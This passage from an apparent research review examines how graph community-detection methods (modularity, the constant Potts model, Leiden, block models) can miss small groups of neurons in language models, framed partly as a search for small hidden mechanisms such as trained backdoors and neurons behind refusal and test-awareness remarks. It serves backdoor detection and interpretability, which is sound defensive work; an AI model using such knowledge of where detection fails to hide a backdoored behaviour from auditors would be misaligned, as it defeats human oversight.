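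ULCMOD starts from a table with a row for every neuron and a column for every text sample. This amounts to a graph with two kinds of node, in which neurons are linked to samples rather than directly to each other. Yu and colleagues took 1,200 instructions from each of seven categories, such as coding, translation and ethics, and used 7,000 of the 8,400 to find modules. For each neuron and sample, they averaged the absolute activation over all tokens. They then standardised each neuron's averages, so that a value of 1 means one standard deviation above that neuron's mean. The averaging already reduces the influence of brief activity, because a neuron that is active on only one token of a 500-token sample gets an average of 1/500 of that activation.

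Each module k consists of a set of neurons U_k and a set of samples S_k, and every neuron and every sample belongs to exactly one module. The algorithm starts from an ordinary clustering. It moves each neuron in turn to whichever module gives the highest score, does the same for each sample, and repeats both steps until nothing moves. The score is ξ × B. The first factor, ξ, is the average standardised activation over all pairs of a neuron and a sample in the same module. The second is a balance term:

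B = K / Σ_k 1/(|U_k||S_k|)

This is the harmonic mean of the modules' sizes, where size is the number of neurons times the number of samples. Yu and colleagues added it because maximising ξ alone can produce one very large module and many tiny ones. They chose the harmonic mean because small values lower it sharply.

For N neurons, M samples and K modules, B has a maximum of NM/K², reached when every module has an equal share of the neurons and samples. The table compares this maximum with the values Yu and colleagues report for Qwen2.5-7B, and with B if one module had ten neurons and an equal share of the samples.

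| K | Average neurons per module | Largest possible B | Reported B | B with one ten-neuron module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 106,086 | 148.5 million | 145.2 million | 0.07 million |
| 10 | 53,043 | 37.1 million | 35.9 million | 0.07 million |
| 15 | 35,362 | 16.5 million | 15.9 million | 0.07 million |
| 20 | 26,522 | 9.3 million | 8.9 million | 0.07 million |

The reported values are 96% to 98% of the maximum, so the modules must be fairly similar in size. Even at K = 20, B could not reach 8.9 million if any module had fewer than about 8,000 neurons. Zhao, Feng and their colleagues used sets of 1,250 to 5,000 neurons to control refusal and remarks about being tested, and all of these sets would be too small to form their own module.

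At K = 20, with 350 samples per module, a ten-neuron module adds 1/3,500 to the sum in the formula, while the other 19 modules together add about 1/514,000. B therefore falls from 9.3 million to about 70,000, a factor of more than 130. A higher ξ cannot make up for this, because the small module supplies only 3,500 of about 186 million neuron-sample pairs. If its ten neurons were equally active on its own 350 samples and silent on all others, their standardised activation on those samples would be 4.4. That would raise ξ, which Yu and colleagues report as about 1.0, by less than 0.0001. Giving the small module more of the samples helps, but even with the best possible split, B is one-twelfth of the maximum. The ten neurons will end up in a group of some 26,500, making up 0.04% of it.

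Raising K helps only up to a point. Every module must contain at least one sample, so 7,000 samples allow at most 7,000 modules, with an average of 76 neurons each.

ULCMOD can still be a good method for mapping broad abilities, which is what Yu and colleagues wanted. A simple classifier given only how active each of the 20 modules was identified a new sample's category 82% of the time, against 14% by chance and 79% with modules from k-means, a standard clustering method. Raising K from 10 to 20 in the 3-billion-parameter model split a programming module into more specialised ones, including one for debugging. But these tests measure how well modules track seven broad categories, so failing to find a backdoor would not lower the score. Yu and colleagues did not ablate the modules to check what they do.

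Their comparisons with other methods had similar limits. To save computation, some of the competing algorithms clustered 10,000 ready-made groups of neurons, about 53 neurons each in the 7B model, so a ten-neuron module could have disappeared before the main clustering began. With K = 20, spectral clustering had a B below 0.05 million, so at least one of its modules must have had very few neurons, very few samples or both. Such a module may well be noise, but it is worth examining in a search for small mechanisms, as are the nearly disconnected groups that Filan and colleagues removed by retraining.

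### Neurons with more than one job

A partition of neurons works best if each neuron has one function. For years most interpretability researchers believed this was rarely true. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both the fronts of cars and the faces of cats. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons. If so, a neuron's place in a graph would reflect an arbitrary mixture of functions.

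In October 2026 Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, including Cammarata, had misread this evidence. Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". From these, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. On this account, a neuron that seems to mix unrelated things has usually started with one thing and expanded to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and then also "do it yourself".

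The essay got a mixed reception. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. Cammarata also warns that the percentages depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one job.

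Better-controlled work supports a weaker version of the claim. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) traced what drives each neuron in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and what uses its output. Most of the neurons had a single or dominant role, though some were mixed. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, though a neuron could still do different things at different times. Together with the small circuits of Arora and colleagues, these results make neurons a much more defensible choice of node than they seemed a few years ago.

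Each prediction may involve many neurons even if the neurons are interpretable. Tigges and colleagues could switch off the weakest 92.2% of the activations they tested with only a 2.9% rise in loss, a measure of prediction error. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai allowed the same rise in loss in 23 open models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 neurons per token, and the largest needed about 286,000, or some 4,600 per layer. A graph of only the five most influential neurons per layer is therefore very selective, although influence on one prediction is a different measure from effect on overall loss.

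Neurons with more than one job can make a small module hard to find, even if most neurons have only one. If 10% of neurons have more than one job and they are spread evenly, 47% of six-neuron modules contain at least one, as do 95% of 28-neuron modules. Suppose two modules of ten fully linked neurons share one neuron. A partition can place that neuron in only one of them, so its nine links to the other become links between modules, which favours merging the two. If the modules share several neurons, they may not look separate at all.

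Cammarata's 90% also refers to poles (a neuron's positive or negative activations), while nearly every graph has one node per neuron. A neuron whose positive and negative activations have different roles counts as clean for Cammarata, but its single node in the graph mixes the two roles. Taking absolute values, as ULCMOD does with activations, makes the roles indistinguishable. Using separate nodes for positive and negative activations would fix this but double the number of nodes. Tigges and colleagues' method of sorting a neuron's activity into distinct roles could go further by giving each role its own node, if it detects rare roles. They describe a neuron for Colorado that occasionally has a second role related to tornadoes.

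A hidden behaviour may well depend on such second roles. Shone and Dunlap also compared fine-tuned models with their original versions and concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had. If so, the neurons behind a newly trained backdoor would also have older functions, which they perform far more often, and most of their links would be to other neurons involved in those older functions.

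## The size below which modularity merges modules

In 2007 Fortunato and Barthélemy proved that maximising modularity can merge even clear communities, and the proof needs only the modularity formula.

### When merging raises the score

Take two communities with l₁ and l₂ internal links, total degrees d₁ and d₂, and l₁₂ links between them. The rest of the partition stays the same, so only these two matter. Kept apart, they contribute

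l₁/L − (d₁/2L)² + l₂/L − (d₂/2L)²

to the modularity. Merged, they contribute

(l₁ + l₂ + l₁₂)/L − ((d₁ + d₂)/2L)²

Subtracting the first from the second cancels the internal links and leaves

ΔQ = l₁₂/L − d₁d₂/2L²

Merging therefore raises the modularity whenever

l₁₂ > d₁d₂/2L

The right-hand side is the expected number of links between the two communities if links were placed at random. Community 1 has d₁ link ends, and the other end of each would fall in community 2 with probability d₂/2L. Good, de Montjoye and Clauset (2009) point out in *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts* that whether to merge the communities depends on the links between them. Their internal structure affects the decision only through their total degrees.

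As a graph's total number of links L grows, the number of links expected by chance between two small communities shrinks towards zero, but the actual number is at least one if they are connected. Once the expected number is below one, a single link is enough for modularity to merge them.

To find the size at which this happens, suppose each community has l internal links, one link to the other community and one to the rest of the graph. Each total degree is then 2l + 2, and merging raises the modularity if

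1 > (2l + 2)²/2L, or l < √(L/2) − 1

Fortunato and Barthélemy drop the −1, which makes no difference in a large graph, and give the threshold as √(L/2).

The limit comes from the modularity score itself, so a better algorithm for maximizing the score does not remove it. *Quantum Community Detection for Data Analysis* (2026) lists this limit among the drawbacks of modularity methods.

### A ring of cliques

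A clique is a group in which every node links to every other. Fortunato and Barthélemy's example has 30 cliques of five nodes, arranged in a ring with one link between neighbouring cliques. Each clique has 10 internal links and a total degree of 22, and the whole network has L = 300 + 30 = 330 links.

| Partition | Calculation | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Each clique on its own | 30 × [10/330 − (22/660)²] | 0.876 |
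| Neighbouring cliques in pairs | 15 × [21/330 − (44/660)²] | 0.888 |

Merging neighbouring cliques into pairs gives a higher modularity than keeping all 30 separate, even though the individual cliques are the obvious modules. Random placement would put an average of 22²/660 = 0.73 links between two neighbouring cliques, and the graph has one, so merging them raises modularity.

In a ring of n cliques of m nodes each, grouping neighbouring cliques in pairs gives higher modularity than keeping them separate once n exceeds m(m − 1) + 2. For five-node cliques, pairs score higher from the 23rd clique on, although adding it changes nothing inside the other 22. The best groups grow as the ring gets longer. By Good and colleagues' formula, groups of three score higher than pairs once there are more than 66 cliques, and with 1,000 cliques the best groups contain about ten. Berry, Hendrickson and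 colleagues (2009), in *Tolerating the Community Detection Resolution Limit with Edge Weighting*, ran a standard modularity algorithm on a ring of 1,000 cliques and got 108 groups.

In *Limited resolution in complex network community detection with Potts model approach*, Kumpula, Saramäki and colleagues took a small network of four ten-node groups, for which keeping the groups separate scored far better than merging them. When they attached a clique of 60 nodes by a single link, merging the four groups scored better, although none of the links among their nodes had changed. In a language model, the links among neurons in the last few layers could likewise determine whether two modules in the first few layers stay separate.

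Researchers disagree about whether this is a fault. Arthur (2024), in *Constraints on Meso-Scale Structure in Complex Networks*, derives the limit from a general requirement that any structure show more links, or fewer, than the node degrees alone would produce. By that standard, one link between two tiny groups in a huge graph is an excess, and the score is working as designed. Kumpula and colleagues call the limit a flaw and expect it in any method that compares the whole graph with a random one. Good and colleagues attribute the problem to the comparison, because a random graph lets a link from any module end anywhere, which is seldom realistic. The practical effect for someone looking for small modules is the same on all three views.

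### Larger modules and the two thresholds

The threshold of √(L/2) is for communities with almost no outside links. Communities with more can merge at much larger sizes. Suppose that for every internal link, each of two equal communities has a links to the other and b links to the rest of the graph. Its total degree is then (a + b + 2)l, and the two merge if

l < 2aL/(a + b + 2)²

Fortunato and Barthélemy consider only communities with at least as many link ends inside as outside, which means a + b can be at most 2. The threshold is highest, at L/4, when a = 2 and b = 0. Two communities of that size would make up the entire graph, with a quarter of the links inside each and half between them, so real modules will rarely approach this upper bound. With more moderate values, the threshold can still be substantial. If there is one link between the communities for every ten inside each (a = 0.1),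 and each has as many links to the rest of the graph as inside (b = 1), the threshold is about 2% of all the links in the graph.

The abstract of Fortunato and Barthélemy's paper gives a third figure, √(2L), which is easy to confuse with √(L/2). It is twice as large because it describes the merged pair, in which two communities of √(L/2) links each form a group of about √(2L) links. The smaller figure helps predict whether a module of known size would stay separate, and the larger one helps assess a group that the algorithm has returned. Any returned group with fewer than √(2L) internal links could be a combination of smaller communities, even if few links connect them. A larger group could also be a combination, but only if its parts have more links between them.

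Most communities found with modularity can fall below this limit. An earlier study had used modularity to divide a network of about 410,000 products sold by Amazon, with 2.5 million links between products often bought together, into 1,684 communities. Fortunato and Barthélemy estimated that over 95% of these communities had fewer than √(2L) links, about 2,200, and so needed closer examination.

### A graph the size of Llama-3.1-8B

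Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 14,336 MLP neurons each, or 458,752 in all. If a graph of these neurons has an average degree of 50, the number of links L is 458,752 × 50/2, or about 11.5 million. The threshold √(L/2) is then about 2,400 internal links. A clique needs 70 neurons to have that many.

The average degree is an assumption. It depends on how strong a connection must be for the researcher to count it as a link. The next table shows how much the size below which modularity merges modules changes with the average degree.

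| Average degree | Links in the graph | Threshold in internal links | Smallest clique that stays separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 million | 1,100 | 47 neurons |
| 50 | 11.5 million | 2,400 | 70 neurons |
| 500 | 115 million | 7,600 | 124 neurons |
| 5,000 | 1.15 billion | 24,000 | 220 neurons |

Making the graph 500 times denser raises the threshold number of links by a factor of 22, but the size of a clique at that threshold by a factor of less than five, because the number of links in a clique grows roughly with the square of its size. A rough guess at the density is therefore enough to tell that cliques of a few dozen neurons are at risk of being merged.

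The group that Shilov and colleagues found behind "an" has six neurons, which can have at most 15 links between them. At an average degree of 50, that is 160 times too few to be safe from merging. A clique of six that is barely connected to the rest of the graph is safe from merging with another like it only if the graph has fewer than about 500 links. Shilov and colleagues could find their group because they used the constant Potts model instead of modularity. This model compares link density with a fixed number rather than with a random graph. The popular Louvain algorithm, run on the same graph with its usual score, modularity, would be subject to the limits in the table.

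A small module can merge with a much larger neighbour as well as with one its own size. Suppose the six neurons have all 15 links among themselves and ten to the outside, for a total degree of 40. One link is then enough to merge them with any group whose total degree is below 2L/40, or 573,000. At 50 links per neuron, that is a group of about 11,500 neurons. Kumpula and colleagues caution that such a calculation shows only that the best partition will not contain both groups separately, not which neighbour a module ends up with.

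Mechanisms of thousands of neurons, like some of those measured for refusal and remarks about being tested, are well above the threshold for a single link, but they can still be merged. Two groups of 1,000 neurons with average degree have 50,000 link ends each, and random placement would put 109 links between them. Merging the groups raises the modularity if they share more than 109 links, which is just 0.2% of each group's link ends. For two groups of 5,000, the figure is about 2,700 links, or 1.1%. Unrelated groups would usually stay below these levels, because their few outside links would be scattered over the whole model. Two mechanisms that work together, such as one that recognises harm and one that words the refusal, could easily exceed them.

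A researcher can lower the threshold by building a smaller graph. A graph of one Llama-3.1-8B layer with the same average degree has about 358,000 links, and cliques of 30 neurons stay separate in it. However, no single-layer graph contains the whole of a module that spans six layers. Collecting more prompts can make merging more likely if most of the new links fall outside the module, because they raise L.

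### Weighted and dense graphs

Most graphs built from language models have weighted links, and weights can help. Berry and colleagues repeated the derivation for a graph with total link weight W, in which the heaviest link between communities has weight ε. A community may merge if its internal weight is below

√(Wε/2) − ε

When every weight is 1, this threshold equals the earlier one. Weak links between communities lower the threshold, which can become arbitrarily small.

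In the Llama graph, with an average degree of 50 and an average weight of 1, reducing ε, the weight of the links between modules, to 0.01 lowers the threshold from 2,400 to about 240, or a clique of 23 neurons. To keep a six-neuron clique with ordinary internal links separate, ε would have to be about 0.00004. If ε stayed at 1, the links inside the clique would have to be about 160 times as strong as average. Some real modules may have links that strong if the weights measure how far two neurons exceed the co-occurrence expected by chance. Kumpula and colleagues are right that weights alone do not solve the problem, since one ordinary link between two small groups is still more than random placement would give.

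Berry and colleagues also found a way to create the contrast. They reweighted each link according to how many neighbouring links lie on short cycles with it, and repeated this several times. Links inside a clique lie on many triangles, but a link between two cliques in the ring lies on none, so its weight falls. On the ring of 1,000 cliques, one round raised the number of groups found from 108 to 263, and five rounds recovered all 1,000. The ring is an ideal case for this method. In a graph of neurons that each have several functions, links between modules would often lie on short cycles too, and would keep more of their weight.

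Good and colleagues show that the distribution of outside weight can matter as much as its total. In the ring of cliques, they spread each clique's two outside links evenly over all the other cliques, keeping the total weight inside and outside each clique the same. With 30 cliques, the weight between any two is 2/29, or 0.07, far below the 0.73 that random placement would give. Merging two cliques now lowers the modularity, no matter how many cliques there are.

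A graph in which every neuron is weakly connected to every other, such as one built from dot products of their weight vectors, may resemble this second network. But all 458,752 neurons form about 105 billion pairs, and thresholding the graph to an average degree of 50 keeps roughly one pair in 9,000. This removes the weak background links and leaves a few strong links between particular modules, the arrangement that causes merging in the ring. Thresholding makes the search computationally feasible, but it can therefore bring the resolution limit back. It can also prevent merging, because a module that loses all its outside links cannot gain modularity by merging.

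Radicchi, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Detectability threshold in weighted modular networks*, found that widely varying edge weights can make communities harder to detect, and that weights unrelated to the communities are worse than no weights.

Brain researchers have argued about how much the resolution limit matters in their weighted graphs. In *Dynamic reconfiguration of human brain networks during learning*, Bassett, Wymbs and colleagues (2010) scanned people while they practised finger sequences. They linked 112 brain regions according to how closely the regions' activity varied together, then maximised modularity, usually finding three or four modules. In their supplement, they acknowledge the limit but say its effects tend to be much milder in small, dense, weighted networks like theirs.

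In *Modular structure of brain functional networks*, Nicolini and Bifone (2016) compared modularity with Surprise, a score based on how unlikely a random graph would be to have so many links inside its groups. They used two graphs of 638 brain regions, one from people at rest and one linking regions active in the same tasks. Modularity found four large modules in each. Surprise found 51 communities in the first graph and 28 in the second, ranging in size from 119 regions to one. Many of the larger communities matched known systems, such as those for vision and movement. Thirty-two of the 51 had fewer than five regions, and groups that small are the most vulnerable to noise, but the partitions changed little when Nicolini and Bifone disturbed up to 10% of the links.

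Surprise in that form works only on unweighted graphs, so the experiment doesn't directly contradict Bassett and colleagues. Nicolini, Bordier and Bifone (2016) extended it to weighted graphs in *Community detection in weighted brain connectivity networks beyond the resolution limit*. On simulated brain scans containing modules of known sizes, the weighted version detected small modules better than modularity did, so modularity still had trouble with small modules in these weighted graphs. But Nicolini and colleagues had removed the weakest links first, which leaves open how serious the limit is in a truly dense graph.

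The reply from Bassett and colleagues is reasonable for 112 brain regions, but it is much less convincing for a language model, whose graph has about 4,000 times as many nodes and usually keeps only a tiny fraction of the possible links.

### Finding a merged module again

A module that has merged with others usually remains whole inside one of the groups. Kumpula and colleagues show that splitting a clique or near-clique lowers the score at any reasonable setting. The resolution limit is therefore a reason to distrust the list of groups, but not to think that the module is missing from the graph.

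Fortunato and Barthélemy tried looking inside. They maximised modularity on five real networks, then cut out each group and maximised modularity again within it.

| Network | Links | Groups at first | Groups after looking inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene regulation in yeast | 1,079 | 9 | 57 |
| Gene regulation in *E. coli* | 519 | 27 | 76 |
| Electronic circuit | 819 | 11 | 70 |
| Social network | 182 | 10 | 21 |
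| Nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* | 2,345 | 4 | 15 |

The finer partitions had lower modularity in the full graph, so optimising modularity further would not have found them. Yet each of the smaller groups still had more internal links than expected if links were placed at random.

Other work on the worm suggests that some small communities are also functional modules. *Case studies in network community detection* (Shai, Stanley and colleagues, 2017) describes how Granell, Gómez and Arenas studied the worm's 302 neurons. Ordinary modularity gave five communities, which mainly reflected where the neurons are in the body. Granell and colleagues then repeated the search at many finer scales and kept the sets of neurons that stayed together across them. They found nine sets of fewer than ten neurons and could tentatively assign a role to eight, including two involved in pulling back the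 head and one in responding to smell and temperature.

For the Llama graph, two further rounds could in principle be enough to separate the six-neuron clique, which has 15 links. A group from the first round with √(2L) internal links has about 4,800. Treated as its own graph, it has a threshold of about 49 links, which is still too high for the clique. The largest doubtful group from the second round has about 98 links, which gives a threshold of seven in the third, so the clique would then be separated. This assumes that each round merges only barely connected communities. Modules with more links between them would take longer to separate, or might never separate.

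Fortunato and Barthélemy call splitting groups further "not safe", because each round ignores the links that lead out of the group, and these may show where a node belongs. Splitting also has no natural stopping point. Even random graphs can reach high modularity, so repeated splitting will produce small groups where no real ones exist. To limit this, *Module detection in complex networks using integer optimisation* splits each group only once and judges the result by its modularity as a separate network. One extra round would reduce this risk but would not be enough for the six neurons above.

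Comparing several runs may help separate real modules from arbitrary ones. Good and colleagues found that a graph with many communities has an enormous number of partitions with almost the same modularity. With k equal communities, merging two lowers modularity by at most 2/k². That is 0.005 for 20 communities and about 0.0000002 for 3,000, which is too small a difference for most algorithms to detect. Different runs will therefore combine the same small modules in different ways. Neurons that stay together while their neighbours change from run to run are good candidates for a separate module, and a researcher can test them by ablation without first deciding which partition is correct.

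## Choosing a resolution and other ways to recover small groups

Splitting groups further and comparing repeated runs both keep the modularity score as it is. A researcher who wants small modules to appear in the partition itself has to change the score or stop dividing the whole graph at once.

The Louvain algorithm moves single nodes between groups, then treats each group as one node and repeats, producing a new level of groups each round. In *Community detection in networks: A user guide*, Fortunato and Hric (2016) pass on advice from Louvain's developers to use the lowest level instead of the one with the highest modularity. This avoids some unnatural mergers and needs no extra computation. However, the lowest level depends on the order in which the algorithm visits the nodes, and its groups may not be the right size.

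### Modularity with a resolution parameter

The usual next step is to multiply the random-placement term by a resolution parameter γ, as Reichardt and Bornholdt proposed:

Q_γ = Σ_s [ l_s/L − γ(d_s/2L)² ]

Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary modularity. Two communities merge only if l₁₂ > γd₁d₂/2L, so a high enough γ separates them. But a higher γ also increases the penalty on every other group, and the increase is largest for large groups because the penalty grows with the square of a group's total degree.

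Krings and Blondel (2011), in *An upper bound on community size in scalable community detection*, describe a network of 160 links that consists of a clique of 16 nodes and four cliques of four. One link joins the large clique to each small one, and two links join each pair of small cliques. At γ = 1, the best partition merges the four small cliques. Each has a total degree of 19, so they separate only when γ exceeds 2 × 320/19², or 1.77. The large clique breaks up before that. A node in it with no outside links has 15 links to the other members, compared with an expected 15 × 229/320, or 10.7, under random placement. Splitting that node off raises modularity once γ exceeds 1.4. At γ = 1.5, Krings and Blondel found 16 single nodes in place of the large clique, while the small cliques were still merged.

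The size of the whole graph doesn't affect whether raising γ first separates two small communities or breaks a large one. Xiang and Hu (2011), in *Limitation of multi-resolution methods in community detection*, compared the γ at which each happens and found that the total number of links cancels out. If a single link joins the small communities and the large one has few outside links, the large one breaks first when its total degree exceeds the product of the small ones' total degrees. For example, two six-neuron cliques with two outside links each have total degrees of 32, whose product is 1,024. A clique of 33 neurons has a total degree above that. Xiang and Hu tested this on rings that mixed large and small cliques. A range of γ recovered all the cliques when they had 16 and six nodes, but when they had 48 and six, the large ones had split into 288 single nodes by the time the small ones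 separated.

Most communities are less tightly linked than cliques and break even sooner. In Lancichinetti and Fortunato (2011), in *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection*, the large community is a random graph, which nobody would want an algorithm to divide. There is always some way to cut a random graph in half that severs fewer links than an average cut, and a high γ rewards it. If the community has M_S internal links and the best cut severs a share α of them, then a γ that keeps it whole and also separates two n-node cliques joined by one link exists only if

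(n(n − 1) + 2)² ≥ M_S/α

When each node has ten links, α is about a quarter, so for six-node cliques the largest random community that can stay whole has about 50 nodes.

Lancichinetti and Fortunato also tested the method on artificial graphs of 10,000 nodes, with communities of 10 to 1,000 nodes and an average of 20 links per node. Only 10% or 30% of each node's links went outside its community, so the communities were well separated. Even so, at every value of γ, merging and splitting put at least 10% of the nodes in the wrong group, and often many more. Results were no better on graphs of 50,000 nodes. The wrong partitions scored higher than the correct one, so the algorithm did not cause the errors.

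There is a principled way to choose γ if all communities are alike. According to *On community structure in complex networks* (2019), maximising Q_γ at one particular γ is equivalent to fitting a block model in which every community has the same internal link rate. When communities differ, there may be no single γ that works.

For the Llama-3.1-8B graph with an average degree of 50, separating two barely connected six-neuron cliques requires a resolution γ of about 22,400. At that resolution, Krings and Blondel's upper bound limits any community of average-degree neurons to 21 members, so a mechanism of 5,000 such neurons would be split into at least 239 communities.

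These results show that a single correct partition may be unattainable, but a search for small modules does not need one. In Xiang and Hu's harder test, all twelve small cliques appeared intact at a high γ. A researcher can run the algorithm at many settings and pool the groups as candidates. The resulting list will be long and include many fragments of larger communities, and a fragment of six neurons looks much like a module of six. Raising γ may not break every fragment into single nodes before it splits the modules, since Lancichinetti and Fortunato show that linked pairs of low-degree nodes can stay together at values of γ that split the cliques.

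### The constant Potts model

The constant Potts model (CPM) drops the comparison with a random graph. Traag, Van Dooren and Nesterov (2011), in *Narrow scope for resolution-limit-free community detection*, introduced it, and its current form is

H = Σ_c [ e_c − γn_c(n_c − 1)/2 ]

Here e_c is the number of links inside group c and n_c is its number of nodes, so the second term is γ times the number of pairs in the group. Merging two groups adds the l₁₂ links between them to the score and subtracts γ for each of the n₁n₂ new pairs, so it raises the score only if l₁₂/(n₁n₂) > γ. The parameter γ is therefore a density threshold. Links should be denser than γ inside each group and sparser than γ between any two groups.

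Two cliques of n nodes have n² possible links between them. If only one of those links exists, the cliques merge only when γ is below 1/n², which is 0.028 for cliques of six neurons and 0.01 for cliques of ten. This threshold doesn't depend on the total number of links, so adding more cliques to the ring never causes a merger. *Local resolution-limit-free Potts model for community detection* (Ronhovde and Nussinov, 2008) describes an earlier version of the method that also penalises missing links. They ran it on artificial graphs of up to 40 million nodes and over a billion links, so a graph's size alone doesn't rule it out.

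Traag and colleagues call a score "resolution-limit-free" if any selection of groups from a graph's best partition is still a best partition after all the other nodes are deleted. CPM meets this condition because whether it merges two groups depends only on the nodes and links within and between them. Modularity does not, since deleting the rest of the graph changes L. Removing L from the formula and comparing links with the product of the degrees alone would not fix this, because deleting nodes also changes the degrees of those that remain.

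Although CPM is called "resolution-limit-free", it still merges cliques if γ is too low. At γ = 0.001, for example, it merges a ring of six-node cliques into groups of seven cliques, however long the ring is. It also breaks up any group with a density below γ, because splitting the group into single nodes would score higher. The table shows both limits for a graph in which each neuron has 50 links.

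| γ | Smallest clique that stays separate from an equal neighbour joined by one link | Largest possible module, if all 50 links of each member are internal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 neurons | 501 neurons |
| 0.01 | 11 neurons | 5,001 neurons |
| 0.001 | 32 neurons | 50,001 neurons |
| 0.0001 | 101 neurons | The whole graph |

No row suits both a six-neuron module and a mechanism of 5,000 neurons. Separating the six-neuron cliques requires γ above 0.028, which limits modules to about 1,800 neurons. The limit would be lower for real modules because many of their links go outside the module. A search for modules of unknown size therefore needs several values of γ, as with tuned modularity.

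If every node in a fixed graph has the same degree, the two scores give identical partitions once γ is rescaled. The advantages of CPM are that γ keeps its meaning when the graph grows, and that a module doesn't become easier to merge because its neurons have few links. The drawback is that CPM doesn't adjust for neurons with many links. Neurons that are influential on most prompts can form a dense group just because they are often active, unless the links already correct for frequency, as those of Shilov and colleagues do.

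Published tests of CPM need careful reading because the testers usually knew the correct communities in advance. Traag and colleagues set γ halfway between the average density inside the planted communities and the density outside them, a value nobody can calculate for a real graph. With this γ, CPM performed extremely well on communities of 20 to 100 nodes. Modularity with an equally well-chosen γ did about as well, and better when the communities had many outside links. Traag and colleagues attribute the good results to the choice of γ, not to the absence of a resolution limit. When Lancichinetti and Fortunato widened the range of community sizes to 10 to 1,000 nodes, CPM failed to recover the planted partition even with few links between communities.

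When the correct partition is unknown, researchers look for values of γ at which the partition is stable across repeated runs, over a range of nearby values or after small changes to the graph. These checks work well when most of the graph has one natural scale. They are less useful for finding one small module, because six neurons can stay together while almost all of the partition around them changes. It makes more sense to track the range of γ over which each candidate group stays together.

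### The Leiden algorithm

Whichever score is used, an algorithm has to search for a partition that scores well. The Louvain algorithm has a weakness separate from the resolution limit. It may move a node that connects two halves of a group into another group, leaving the halves with no direct connection. It then merges the group into a single node and can no longer separate the halves. Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018), in *From Louvain to Leiden*, found that up to 16% of Louvain's communities were disconnected and up to 25% were badly connected.

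The Leiden algorithm adds a step between moving nodes and combining them. Within each group, it starts again from single nodes and merges only those that are well connected, so one group can become several. These smaller groups become the nodes of the next level, where they can still move separately. Every group that Leiden returns is connected. If it runs for long enough, moving any subset of a group elsewhere would not raise the score, but Leiden does not guarantee the best partition.

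Leiden is also fast. On a citation network of 9.8 million nodes and about 100 million links, its first pass took about two minutes on a large server, and later passes took about 40 seconds each. The Llama graph has about a ninth as many links, so running Leiden at dozens of values of γ is practical. Leiden can optimise either score, but it is subject to the resolution limit when it optimises modularity. To judge a negative result, a reader therefore needs to know which score Leiden optimised and at which γ.

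### Methods without a resolution parameter

Some methods avoid choosing γ. Infomap, for example, looks for groups that give a short description of a random walk on the graph. In Lancichinetti and Fortunato's tests with widely varying community sizes, Infomap recovered the right partition throughout the range they tried. They still expect it to have a resolution limit that appears only in larger networks, and their graphs had about one-fortieth as many nodes as Llama-3.1-8B has MLP neurons.

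Surprise, the score that found many small groups of brain regions, is another option. Traag, Aldecoa and Delvenne (2015), in *Detecting communities using asymptotical surprise*, derived an approximation that makes it practical for large graphs. If q is the share of links inside groups and q₀ is the share of all pairs of nodes inside groups, the score is approximately

L × [ q log(q/q₀) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − q₀)) ]

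The resolution limit hardly affects this score, which instead tends to divide large communities and return too many groups. Someone who will test every candidate by ablation is better off with too many groups than too few.

Fitting a stochastic block model protects better against groups that are only noise. One common approach chooses the partition with the shortest description of the graph. The description first gives the groups and the number of links between each pair of them, then the exact position of every link given those numbers. More groups shorten the second part but lengthen the first. Peixoto (2019) explains in *Bayesian stochastic blockmodeling* that this trade-off prevents overfitting. When Peixoto shuffled the links of a network of American college football teams, the method returned a single group, whereas maximising modularity can find apparent structure in a random graph.

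The same caution can hide real groups. Peixoto's example has 64 cliques of ten nodes with no links between them at all. The plain block model returns 32 groups of two cliques each. Suppose C equal cliques, with N nodes and E links in total, form B equal groups. For large graphs, the part of the description length that depends on B is approximately

−(E − N) log₂ B + [B(B + 1)/2] log₂ E

The first term is how much knowing the groups shortens the description, and the second is how much listing the number of links between them lengthens it. The approximation is too rough to predict the exact answer for a graph this small, but it shows the cause. Going from 32 groups to 64 expands the list from 528 entries to 2,080, even though nearly all the new entries are zero. In general, the maximum number of groups the plain model can find is proportional to √N.

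The nested block model shortens that list by finding patterns in it. It treats each group as a node, fits a second block model to the links between groups, and repeats this until one group remains. This version finds all 64 cliques. The maximum number of groups it can find is proportional to N/log N.

Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, so √N is 677 and N/log N is about 35,000. If both constants of proportionality were 1, the average group would have at least 677 neurons in the plain model and 13 in the nested one. These figures are only rough, because the constants are unknown. In the 64-clique example, the plain model found 32 groups among 640 nodes, although √640 is only about 25. The figures are also averages, so a small group could appear among much larger ones. Still, the difference between the two versions is so large that a plain block model is a poor choice for finding modules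 of a few dozen neurons. Across many real networks, Peixoto found that the plain model's average group size grew steadily with network size, and that this pattern disappeared with the nested model.

Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *Evidence thresholds of collapsed structured block models*, proved a related limit for a widely used Bayesian version, where the number of groups is of order √(N/log N). For the Llama graph, this is 188 if the constant is again 1. The penalty for each extra group depends on the prior assumptions about link rates, so two programs that both fit a block model can differ in the smallest group they find. Papamichalis and Ruane also describe a different failure. In a network of political blogs, a plain block model separates the most-linked blogs from the rest instead of finding the two political camps. Neurons also differ greatly in how many links they have, so a search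 should use a degree-corrected model, which accounts for these differences.

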